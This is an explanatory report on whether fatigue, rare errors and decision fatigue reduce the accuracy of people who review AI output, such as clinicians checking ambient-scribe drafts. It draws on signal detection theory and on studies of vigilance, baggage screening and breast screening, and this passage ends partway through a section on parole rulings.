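# Fatigue in people who check AI output, and whether rubrics and short breaks keep their reviews accurate

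## What reviewers of AI output do, and how their accuracy is measured

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it, and decides whether to use, correct or reject it. Hospitals, offices and AI companies depend on this work, and some reviewers do it for hours at a time. A defect that gets through review and into use is called an escaped error. The number of escaped errors depends partly on the AI system and partly on the reviewer, whose accuracy may change over a long run of similar items.

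Organisations that worry about tired reviewers usually try a rubric or scheduled breaks. A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging an output, with a standard for each. A micro-break is a pause in work of ten minutes or less. Judging whether either one helps requires a measure of accuracy, and the share of errors caught can be misleading, even though it is the obvious measure.

### What the work looks like

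A hospital doctor's clinic letter to a patient sets out the history, diagnosis and treatment plan after a consultation. Doctors have traditionally dictated these letters for someone else to type, but newer software listens to the consultation and drafts the letter without dictation (*Integration of AI-generated clinic letters in complex paediatric neurosurgery outpatient settings*). Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript, a large language model (a program that has learned from huge quantities of text to predict the next word) turns the transcript into a draft, and the clinician reviews and approves it (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, *For the record*, 2026). NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* requires organisations to ensure that this review and approval happen before anyone acts on the output. The clinician remains fully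 responsible for the accuracy of the record, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026).

Clinicians mostly change the substance of these drafts. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts with final versions for 200 patient visits and 73 clinicians at a Californian medical centre. Of 713 edited passages, 40.0% involved orders for tests or procedures, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses (one passage could involve several). In one example, a draft gave the dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra as "one pump" twice a day, which was corrected to 500 mg. A reviewer can spot that error from the text alone, but clinicians in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* also reported drafts that put a spouse's transplant in the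 patient's own history, which would look plausible to anyone who was not at the visit. O'Kane and colleagues point out that omissions may be even harder to catch, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

Suppose an office worker is checking an AI-written brief on regional sales that contains forty numbers. For each one, the worker has to open the source, find the matching cell and compare the value, unit and year. Errors are seldom obvious from the number alone, since 12.4% is as plausible as 14.2%. A number can also match its source but still mislead if the sentence around it presents a quarterly fall as an annual one.

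Paid raters, who work for an AI developer or one of its contractors, read a chatbot's answers and score them, perhaps from one to five for accuracy, or pick the better of two. The developer uses the scores to train a model or compare versions of it, so a rater's mistake ends up in a dataset. Doctors sometimes do similar work. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them. They looked for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, invented content and bias, and rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if left uncorrected.

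### Approving, correcting and scoring

AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, describes clinicians as turning from authors into reviewers who accept, reject or revise an AI system's output. Accepting or rejecting is a single yes-or-no decision, but revising is more work because the reviewer must find the fault, know what should replace it and write the replacement.

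How much work a reviewer must do depends on the draft. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians in an online portal. In one example, a 32-year-old woman taking a reflux drug wrote about constant nausea, and the AI draft suggested that the drug might require a change in diet. The physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Improving the wording would not have fixed the draft, because it left out a possible cause of the nausea. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, thinks a physician who must change 75% of a message may do better to write it from scratch, and guesses that the benefit becomes substantial only when edits fall below 30%. Both figures are his estimates, as the team has not yet measured how long the editing takes.

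In scoring, the rater places the output on a scale without changing it, and somebody else decides later which scores count as a failure.

Approval and correction leave different evidence about the reviewer. Approval produces yes-or-no decisions that an organisation can compare with the correct answers. Correction produces a log of edits, but counting them can overstate the errors caught because some edits are matters of taste. In the sample that Guo and colleagues studied, for example, 4.5% of edited passages involved abbreviations and 3.1% involved politeness or rapport. The log also omits errors that the reviewer missed, so a clinician who changes little may have received good drafts or may have stopped checking them.

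### Time, load and error rates

Time on task is how long a reviewer has worked without a break. A session is one unbroken stretch of reviewing, and a shift is all the reviewing a person does in a day. A reviewer who works three 90-minute sessions in a day has a shift of four and a half hours, but their time on task never exceeds 90 minutes.

Task load is the number of items a reviewer must judge per minute or hour. O'Kane and colleagues report a mean editing time of 4.5 minutes per draft note in simulations, or about 13 notes an hour for a clinician doing nothing else. Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on attention and working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. It can differ widely at the same task load. Checking 13 one-line replies an hour is light work, but checking 13 figures may not be if each must be traced through several spreadsheets.

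Prevalence is the share of items that are defective, and it depends heavily on what counts as an item. O'Kane and colleagues report invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-drafted notes, which is the prevalence for a reviewer who judges each sentence. If these errors occurred independently, about 36% of thirty-sentence notes would contain at least one, and that would be the prevalence for a reviewer who judges whole notes.

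The hit rate is the share of defective items that the reviewer flags. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. The two rates have separate denominators, so a reviewer who flags everything scores 100% on both. Calculating either rate requires knowing which items were defective. In everyday review, nobody knows this unless a second expert checks the same material or a manager adds planted errors, which are known defects used to test reviewers.

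### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence. Statisticians and perception researchers developed its modern form in the early 1950s, and others have since applied it to medical diagnosis, jury verdicts and factory inspection. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to detecting inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

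In this theory, every item gives the reviewer an impression of wrongness, weak or strong. Defective items give a stronger impression on average, but some look ordinary, and some sound items look odd. Plotted on a line from "seems fine" to "seems wrong", the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, with sound items on the left and defective items on the right. The reviewer picks a point on the line and flags every item to the right of it. The hit rate is the share of defective items that fall beyond that point, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items that do.

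A reviewer's results therefore depend on two separate things. Sensitivity, written d', is how well the reviewer tells defective items from sound ones, measured as the distance between the peaks of the curves. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence of a fault the reviewer wants before flagging an item, shown by the position of the cut-off. Moving the cut-off left raises both hits and false alarms, and moving it right lowers both. To catch more defects while raising fewer false alarms, a reviewer has to reduce the overlap between the curves.

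Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area under the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1. Spreadsheets have the function built in. A d' of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell defective items from sound ones. A c of 0 means that the reviewer leans neither way, a positive c means that they lean towards passing items, and a negative c means that they lean towards flagging them. Some papers leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses the meaning of positive and negative values, so a published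 c needs to be checked against its formula.

Percentage correct, unlike d', can differ between two people who are equally good at telling items apart. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, imagines two people in a test of memory for faces. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly calls 16% of the new ones old. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also calls half of the new ones old. Their memories are equally good, with a d' of 2.0 each, but the second person scores 74% correct and the first 84%, because the second says "old" more readily.

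### One fall in the hit rate, two causes

Suppose a reviewer begins a session by catching 80% of defective items and wrongly flagging 10% of sound ones. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, d' is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and c is −½(0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. Later in the session, the hit rate drops to 65%. The table shows two ways this could happen, with counts for a queue of 1,000 items, 100 of them defective.

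| Point in the session | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c | Errors that escape (of 100) | Sound items flagged (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 20 | 90 |
| Later, if false alarms have fallen | 65% | 4% | 2.14 | 0.68 | 35 | 36 |
| Later, if false alarms have risen | 65% | 17% | 1.34 | 0.28 | 35 | 153 |

If false alarms have fallen to 4%, d' has hardly moved. The reviewer can still tell good items from bad about as well as before, but has become more willing to pass items. If false alarms have risen to 17%, the criterion is nearly where it was and d' has dropped by more than a third, so the reviewer has become worse at telling sound items from defective ones. The hit rate is 65% and 35 errors escape in both cases, so a manager who sees only the hit rate can't tell which has happened. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because it rises from 89%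 to 93% when the reviewer becomes more lenient. Most items are sound, so passing them is usually right.

The two problems need different remedies. Instructions and incentives can shift a criterion, so a lenient reviewer whose manager asks for stricter reviews could return to 80% hits with about 10% false alarms. Given the same instruction, the reviewer whose d' has fallen to 1.34 could return to 80% hits only by wrongly flagging about 31% of sound items, or nearly 280 of the 900, which someone would then have to deal with.

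If 5% of items are defective, a reviewer who judges 60 items in an hour sees three defective ones, so the hit rate for that hour can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Rates of 0% and 100% have no usable z value. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a common correction, which adds 0.5 to both the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to both the number of defective items and the number of sound items. This changes three hits out of three to 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%. The correction is so large that pooling many hours of work is probably wiser. Very low false alarm rates also cause problems. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) observe that false alarms that start at or near zero have no room to fall, so a reviewer who has grown more lenient can't be distinguished from one who has lost sensitivity.

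The formulas also assume that both curves are normal and equally wide, and d' is independent of the criterion only if they are. This assumption can't be checked with yes-or-no decisions, but it can be with graded scores. A five-point scale has four possible cut-offs, each with its own hit rate and false alarm rate, and the pattern across the four pairs shows whether the assumption holds. When a rater picks the better of two answers, there is no criterion, and the share of correct choices measures sensitivity directly, provided that the rater doesn't tend to favour one position, such as the answer on the left.

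A low d' is not always caused by the reviewer. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a person may be formally responsible for checking an AI output but lack the time, knowledge or authority to do it properly. The idea came from Reddit discussions, few of them about AI documentation, so it is a proposal and not a measured effect. But it fits the theory well. A clinician who was not at the consultation and cannot hear the recording has little chance of spotting the misplaced transplant, even when well rested. Only a change in d' over a session, with the items and the available information held constant, points towards fatigue.

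Researchers disagree about which of the two changes usually causes a falling hit rate. Stanislaw and Todorov cite earlier work on factory inspectors, who find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. They attribute this decline mostly to the criterion, and warn that remedies suited to that cause would fail if sensitivity were to blame. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection of rare targets as time on task grows. Skinner and Giesbrecht note that researchers have persistently equated it with a loss of sensitivity, even though many of the experiments recorded little besides the detection rate and so could not have distinguished a loss of sensitivity from a change in criterion.

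## Why people miss more errors as a session goes on

Research on the vigilance decrement began in 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to learn why radar operators on British aircraft were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the task he designed to imitate a radar screen, which he reported in 1948. For two hours, observers watched a line like a clock hand move round a white background in regular steps, and had to report its rare double jumps. Their detection rate fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and then more slowly until the end.

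Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

### What 75 years of experiments have established

The decline has since appeared in hundreds of laboratory studies, sometimes within five minutes of the start, as Gyles, Yamani and McCarley note in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. It occurs with sounds and vibrations as well as images. Averaged across a group, the decline is usually steep at first and then levels off. Hemmerich and colleagues point out that individuals rarely follow this pattern closely and that some experiments find no decline at all.

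It is much less clear what changes in the observer. In 1963 two teams applied signal detection theory to the question and reached opposite answers. Broadbent and Gregory found that observers became stricter about what they would report, while their ability to detect signals (d') held steady. Jane Mackworth and Taylor asked people to watch for a brief pause in a smoothly moving clock hand and found that d' fell, even when observers had to choose between alternatives, a method that leaves no reporting criterion to shift.

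The increase in missed errors depends partly on the task. In the late 1970s Parasuraman sorted the published experiments by type and concluded that sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, fell only when items arrived quickly and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. Sensitivity did not fall when everything needed for the comparison was in view. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 later studies and found losses of sensitivity in most of them, including many where Parasuraman's rule predicted none. Klein and Feltmate, who review this work, conclude that observers often need more evidence before reporting a target as time passes. They think that sensitivity may also fall in some tasks, but that many of the reported losses could be artefacts of measurement.

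### Four explanations and what each predicts

Researchers have offered many explanations for the decline. The four in the table imply different patterns in a reviewer's results, and different remedies.

| Explanation | Hits | False alarms | Response time | Implied remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention runs down | Fall | Rise | Slower | Rest, or easier and slower work |
| The mind wanders | Fall | Fall, if doing nothing counts as passing an item | More variable | More varied or engaging work |
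| The reviewer comes to expect fewer defects | Fall | Fall | Slower when flagging | Correct the expectation, or make defects more frequent |
| The reviewer saves effort | Fall | No clear prediction | Faster, if every item needs an answer | Make careful checking worth the effort |

According to resource theories, attention is a limited supply that demanding work uses up faster than it recovers. As the supply runs low, people find it harder to tell sound items from defective ones, so d' falls. Hemmerich and colleagues cite supporting experiments in which harder tasks produced steeper declines and lack of sleep made the declines worse. But "resources" is a vague term. One proposal is that they are the glucose available to active brain cells, though there is still little evidence for this. These theories also don't easily explain experiments in which people did worse on an undemanding task than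 when they had to do two tasks at once.

That result is easier to explain if the trouble is monotony. On this account, a dull task lets attention drift to other thoughts, and during these lapses the observer barely processes the items. In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025) gave 310 students a ten-minute task in which they pressed a key for every digit except 3. The students periodically rated how far their attention had strayed. From the first third of the task to the last, an accuracy score fell by about 7% while ratings of mind wandering rose by 26%. Students whose minds wandered increasingly also tended to lose the most accuracy, though this is a correlation. The study only partly supports raising motivation or interest as a remedy. Students who reported more of either drifted less as the task went on, but the study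 found no reliable difference in how much their accuracy declined.

According to a compromise called resource-control theory, the total supply of attention stays constant, but people gradually lose control over where it goes. Like the depletion account, this theory can explain a fall in sensitivity.

According to the criterion account, observers often begin a session believing that targets are more common than they are. As they see item after item without an error, they lower their estimate and want stronger evidence before reporting anything, until the number of reports roughly matches the number of real targets. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this idea. It may also explain why Mackworth's urging failed, since telling people to concentrate doesn't tell them how often the hand will jump.

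The three accounts so far fit the usual finding that people respond more slowly as a session goes on. In industrial inspection and X-ray screening, however, people detect fewer targets but respond faster. Rubinstein (2020), in *Divergent response-time patterns in vigilance decrement tasks*, ran three experiments to find out why. The difference depended mostly on how people had to respond when a target was present and when it was absent. It did not depend on whether they had to search for the target or whether the computer set the pace.

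This may matter because the responses a task requires affect how people can save effort on it. Mackworth's observers had to respond only to a double jump, so they could save effort by doing nothing. An inspector who must also press a key to pass each sound item can save effort by pressing it sooner. In Rubinstein's dynamic-allocation resource theory, the attention system withdraws from work that offers little return in whatever way the task allows.

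This theory is the most relevant of the four to AI review because a reviewer usually has to act to approve a draft. It implies that reviewers may look more productive as they tire. But people also spend less time per item as they learn a job, and only an accuracy check can distinguish fatigue from learning.

Several of these processes can operate at once. Klein and Feltmate don't expect any single explanation to cover every case, and think the mix varies by task.

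### Why lost sensitivity is hard to prove

Resource theories depend on a real loss of sensitivity, but many classic experiments could not have measured one properly because their observers made almost no false alarms. As Skinner and Giesbrecht point out, a false-alarm rate near zero has no room to fall.

An observer with a true sensitivity (d') of 4 who detects 80% of targets has a false alarm rate of about 0.08%, and so will most likely raise no false alarms in 500 sound items. If the observer's cut-off then becomes stricter by half a standard deviation, the hit rate drops to 63% and the true false alarm rate to about 0.01%. The count of false alarms will most likely still be zero. With the usual correction for a count of zero, the calculated d' falls from 3.93 to 3.42, even though the observer has only become stricter and is no less sensitive.

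Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that this had happened across much of the modern literature, and designed an experiment to show it. People watched a series of words and reported any that named a four-legged creature. For one group, the other words were all everyday objects, which are hard to mistake for animals. For a second group, some were creatures without four legs, and these lures appeared as often as the targets. When the researchers pooled all the responses, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity. When they compared targets only with lures, which did cause false alarms, the loss disappeared but the stricter criterion remained.

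Fraulini (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*, disputed the argument. Klein and Feltmate agree with the critics that Thomson's team passed over much of the earlier research. One example is Jane Mackworth and Taylor's study, where most conditions produced plenty of false alarms, so a floor effect can't explain the decline they found.

Newer experiments avoid the problem by making some items harder than others. If people miss faint targets more often but still catch obvious ones, they may have become stricter about reporting a target or less sensitive, and the shape of the curve from faint to obvious helps to show which. If they miss obvious targets too, their attention has probably lapsed. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* tested 99 young adults this way and found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses.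 *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* tested 356 people under conditions meant to encourage a loss of sensitivity, with 40 items a minute and moving visual noise. It also found criterion shifts and lapses, but decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity.

Another approach is to require an answer to every item, so that silence no longer counts as a "no". Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, had people judge whether each image in a continuous stream stayed on screen for a short or a long time. Hits and false alarms both fell over time. The criterion c rose by about 0.07 per block of roughly five minutes, and d' did not reliably change. People also left more images unanswered as the session went on, but this did not cause the criterion shift.

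These results count against depletion as the general cause of the decrement, so a falling hit rate is weak evidence that reviewers have become less able to recognise errors. However, the results come from simple visual judgements made over short periods, and sensitivity may still fall in particular tasks.

### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they are not tired. This is called the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools in cluttered displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when 1% did. They were also much quicker to declare a display empty when tools were rare. In a 2007 follow-up with X-ray images of baggage, the share of targets missed rose from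 20% when half of the bags contained one to 46% when 2% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers were less willing to report one, a very large shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but there was no reliable effect on their sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, because the largest effects tended to come from small studies and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data.

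The prevalence effect and the vigilance decrement both reduce the share of errors that reviewers catch, and both can do so by making reviewers less willing to flag something as an error. The vigilance decrement develops with time on task, even if errors stay equally common, whereas the prevalence effect depends on how common errors are and can occur from the start of a session.

In a 1969 study by Baddeley and Colquhoun, observers saw a row of six discs every two seconds and looked for rows in which one disc was slightly larger. Targets appeared in 2% to 36% of rows, depending on the condition. Hit and false-alarm rates were both higher when targets were more common. Within a session, observers' criterion for reporting a target became a little stricter, especially when targets were rare, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d') did not change. In a later experiment,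 12 people searched simulated baggage for 1,000 trials while prevalence went from high to low and back again. The changes in prevalence mainly affected their criterion and the time they spent on bags without a target. Tiredness alone would not make performance follow prevalence in both directions.

A team can mistake the effect of rarer errors for fatigue, or the reverse. If the difficult drafts arrive in the morning and the clean ones in the afternoon, reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors after lunch because there are fewer to find, and rest would not remove that difference.

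The separation is not perfect, however, because rarity also makes a task boring. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most analyses, prevalence added little to the prediction of misses once the researchers accounted for mind wandering. They do not conclude that mind wandering explains the whole effect, because some competing statistical models fitted almost equally well and two decades of other findings would be hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

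Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in criterion when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which probably strengthens the habit of passing items. Without feedback, the shift is smaller and sometimes absent, and in some sorting tasks it reverses. As clear examples become rare in those tasks, people widen the category to include borderline cases. People who check AI output seldom find out immediately whether their decisions were right, so laboratory figures obtained with constant feedback may overstate the shift in their criterion. A reviewer who finds few real errors might also start flagging harmless wording.

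The effect has proved hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven manipulations that Wolfe and other researchers tried, including forced slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that many misses were hasty responses, which people caught when they could go back and correct them. But this option did not remove the effect when people searched realistic baggage images for guns and knives. An undo button may therefore help reviewers correct a hasty approval, but it is unlikely to help with faults they never noticed.

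People are also more likely to miss kinds of targets that rarely appear. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a search game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a reviewer who often corrects names and dates could still miss a type of error that turns up once a month.

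### How closely the laboratory resembles reading an AI draft

AI review most obviously resembles other search and monitoring tasks in that errors are rare, at least for someone who judges drafts sentence by sentence. Few sentences contain invented content, and people in laboratory searches would miss many targets that were equally rare. Someone who judges whole notes sees defective items far more often, so rarity should affect them less. AI review is also repetitive, and reviewers must respond to sound items as well as defective ones, which makes the work more like X-ray screening than like Mackworth's clock.

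The most important difference is that a draft stays on the screen, while Mackworth's double jump lasted only a moment, so an observer who looked away could miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between vigilance experiments and medical screening, where experts study an image until they choose to move on. In a 1971 review, Broadbent concluded that detection did not decline when signals remained visible. A reviewer whose attention drifts for ten seconds can reread the paragraph, but they may approve it without doing so. That error fits Rubinstein's account better than the idea of a momentary lapse.

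Experiments also run at a different pace, often presenting 30 or 40 items a minute, while a clinician may spend several minutes editing one draft note and decides when to open the next. Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that control over the pace helps people stay vigilant. However, relying on memory could make reviewing harder. A worker with the source spreadsheet open beside the brief can compare the two directly, but a clinician may have to check a letter against their memory of the consultation. Parasuraman found losses of sensitivity in tasks that also required people to compare items with a remembered standard, although those tasks ran much faster.

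Laboratory observers also know what they are looking for, whereas a reviewer has to watch for a wrong dose, a misattributed illness and a missing result in the same document. The experiments show little about how that kind of search changes over an hour. They also don't reproduce the stakes of real reviews. The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where people are made to keep a tedious watch they have no reason to care about. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar declines occur in realistic studies of automated driving and in military monitoring.

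The experiment by Gyles and colleagues most closely resembles checking figures. Participants saw sets of four three-digit numbers for 1.5 seconds each and judged whether the numbers together indicated normal or malicious activity on a computer network. One set in five was malicious. Among the 180 people analysed, the rates of hits and false alarms each changed by about one percentage point or less between the first and last four minutes, too little to count as a clear decline. Lapses of attention rose from an estimated 5% of trials to 7%, but people also judged the numbers more precisely, which partly offset the lapses. The task lasted only 12 minutes, so accuracy could fall further over a two-hour session.

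## How much accuracy professional inspectors lose over a session

Few studies have tested people doing their real jobs, where sessions are longer and the stakes are higher than in the laboratory. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 papers on the vigilance decrement in the Medline database and only four that had looked for it in real work. Two of the four studied radar operators. One, a brief wartime report, found that detection dropped after 30 minutes in searches for submarines and after 45 minutes in searches for aircraft. The other mixed simulated signals into live air traffic data for 16 operators and found no drop.

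The best evidence comes from airport baggage screeners and specialists who read breast X-rays. Baggage screeners missed more threats late in a session, but only when they were busy. As a session went on, X-ray readers in England became faster and raised fewer false alarms, with no clear drop in the number of cancers they found, while readers in Norway found slightly fewer cancers.

### Baggage screening

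Airports can measure hit rates because their software routinely inserts stored pictures of weapons and other threats into the X-ray images of real passengers' bags and records whether the screener flags them. Screeners also see threats more often as a result, which helps counter the prevalence effect.

Meuter and Lacherez (2016) used these records from one airport to study sessions of up to 30 minutes. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports their results. When screeners judged few images per minute, their hit rate stayed the same throughout. When they judged more than the median of 5.4 a minute, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. The share of threats they missed therefore more than doubled, from 6% to 13%.

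Buser and colleagues then tested longer sessions over 18 weeks at an international airport. They randomly assigned screeners to two groups and analysed the 41 who completed at least eight sessions. In one group, 22 people could screen for up to 60 minutes, or stop sooner if they felt tired. The other 19 kept to the usual 20 minutes, the legal limit in Europe. Everyone worked in a room away from the checkpoint and had at most 20 seconds to judge each bag. They judged 436,512 images in 2,376 sessions.

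The two groups did equally well. Those allowed longer sessions caught 85.5% of the planted threats, and the others caught 85.7%. However, the first group averaged only 35 minutes at a stretch, so this comparison is weak evidence about accuracy over a full hour.

Within the longer sessions, the hit rate fell only when task load was high. At a task load one standard deviation above average, it dropped from about 87% fairly early in a session to about 81% fairly late (rough estimates from the paper's odds ratios, taken one standard deviation either side of the average time on task). At an average load, it went from about 87% to 85%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The paper prints the coefficient for the interaction between task load and time on task as positive, which would mean the reverse. The minus sign seems to be missing, since the paper's discussion, graph and table of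 odds ratios all indicate a decline.

At every load, screeners became slightly faster and sent slightly fewer bags for a manual search as the session went on, as Rubinstein's effort-saving theory predicts. But the records did not show which of the searched bags were harmless, so the researchers had no false alarm rate and could not tell lower sensitivity from a stricter criterion. In an earlier laboratory study that did measure false alarms, Ghylin and colleagues (2007) had professional screeners work for four hours. Hits, false alarms and response times all fell after the first hour, which suggests a stricter criterion.

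The airport study may understate how much people tire, because screeners who felt tired could leave. The later minutes of long sessions therefore come disproportionately from people who still felt able to work. Screeners recorded that they chose to end 129 of the 1,170 longer sessions. In a survey at the end, 15 screeners said that the work became difficult after 39 minutes, on average, and that the best session length was about 32 minutes.

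Differences between individual screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rates as time on task, task load, date and time of day combined. Screeners viewed 15% of images under a high task load, so preventing busy spells would have raised this airport's overall hit rate only slightly.

### Breast screening

In England two specialists read each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of about 35 women. If both read a batch in the same order and grow less alert towards the end, they will be least alert for the same women. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested a remedy in a randomised trial called CO-OPS. For half of the batches, the two readers worked through the cases in opposite orders, so that each woman had at least one reader who was fairly fresh.

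The trial covered 1,194,147 women, 46 screening centres and 360 readers. Reversing the order made no difference, as readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. At most centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision, which might have hidden an effect, but the result was the same at the 16 centres that prevented this.

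The remedy could work only if readers became less likely to detect cancers during a batch, but they were about as likely to find one in the 40th case as in the first. The share of women they wanted to recall for further tests did fall, from 6.4% to 4.6%.

A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so the decline might have come later. But many readers had worked through several batches without stopping. For their 2024 analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues joined these batches, using records for 1,069,566 women, and counted how many cases each reader had judged since their last break of 20 minutes or more. They followed readers for up to 200 cases, which took most readers over two hours and the faster ones over one hour. They also counted cancers that came to light in the three years after screening to estimate how many the readers had missed.

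Cancer detection did not change significantly over the 200 cases. The mean time per case fell from 73.7 seconds to 55.1, and the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. In a programme that screens two million women a year, that drop would spare 28,400 women a recall, nearly all of whom would have had further tests they didn't need.

Fewer than 1% of the women had cancer, so the result for detection is less precise than one would expect from the number of women. For every five extra cases, the odds of finding a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Compounded over 200 cases, that interval runs from odds about a fifth lower to odds about 3% higher, so detection could still decline modestly by the end of a very long session.

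The changes in speed and recall are much more certain. They appeared in both orders when two readers took the same batch in opposite orders, so easier cases late in a batch are unlikely to explain them. They also persisted when the researchers compared only sessions of similar length, which makes it unlikely that they arose because quick, lenient readers chose longer sessions.

In signal detection terms, the readers' criterion became stricter without a matching change in their sensitivity (d'). At the start of each working day, they recalled about 5% of women. After a shorter break, their recall rate rose only part of the way back to that level.

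Readers who become stricter would normally detect fewer cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English readers missed few additional cancers because they at first recall even women with minimal signs of cancer. As they become stricter, they stop recalling these women first, and few of these women have cancer.

A study of the Norwegian screening programme, covering 610,104 women and 148 radiologists, supports this explanation. Over the first 100 cases, cancer detection fell by 0.2 per 1,000 women, or 5%, and false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000, or 19%. The criterion for flagging a case may have shifted in both countries but started at a different level in Norway, where the shift led to more missed cancers. Norwegian radiologists also sped up as they read more cases, which accounted for 17% of the fall in detection in the study's model. The comparison is limited because the two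 populations differ in their risk of cancer, and the Norwegian study could not rule out that radiologists had put difficult cases aside for later.

Likewise, a reviewer of AI output who flags fewer passages as the session goes on may have stopped quibbling about wording, which does no harm, or may have started to let real errors through. Which is more likely depends on how readily the reviewer flagged passages at the start. The reassuring English result is harder to apply to AI output, because the English readers look for one disease in images of a standard kind, must read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and have their performance audited.

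### Decision fatigue in courts and clinics

Decision fatigue is the idea that making one decision after another tires people and pushes them towards whichever choice takes less effort. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it does not require a rare target that people might miss. It is relevant to checking AI output because approving a draft unchanged is usually the easiest choice.

The best-known evidence is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), a study of 1,112 parole rulings that eight Israeli judges made over 50 days. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the share returned to about 65% after a break. The researchers suggested that refusing was easier because it left the prisoner's situation unchanged. Unfavourable rulings took 5.2 minutes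 on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable ones.

That interpretation assumes that strong and weak cases were equally likely to come up at any point in a session. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) collected 227 further decisions, interviewed lawyers and a parole judge, and argued in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* that prisoners with a lawyer were more likely to appear soon after a break. If having a lawyer improves a prisoner's chances, the approval rate would fall during a session even if the judges never tired.

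Another objection is that scheduling could inflate the effect. If a judge wants to stop for lunch at about one o'clock and puts off any case that looks long, the last cases before lunch will be short, and short cases mostly end in refusal. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, a study of bank credit officers, cites a simulation in which longer approvals inflated the apparent effect of fatigue in this way. But Danziger's team had reported that judges knew nothing about the next case when they decided to take a break, which would make such planning difficult.

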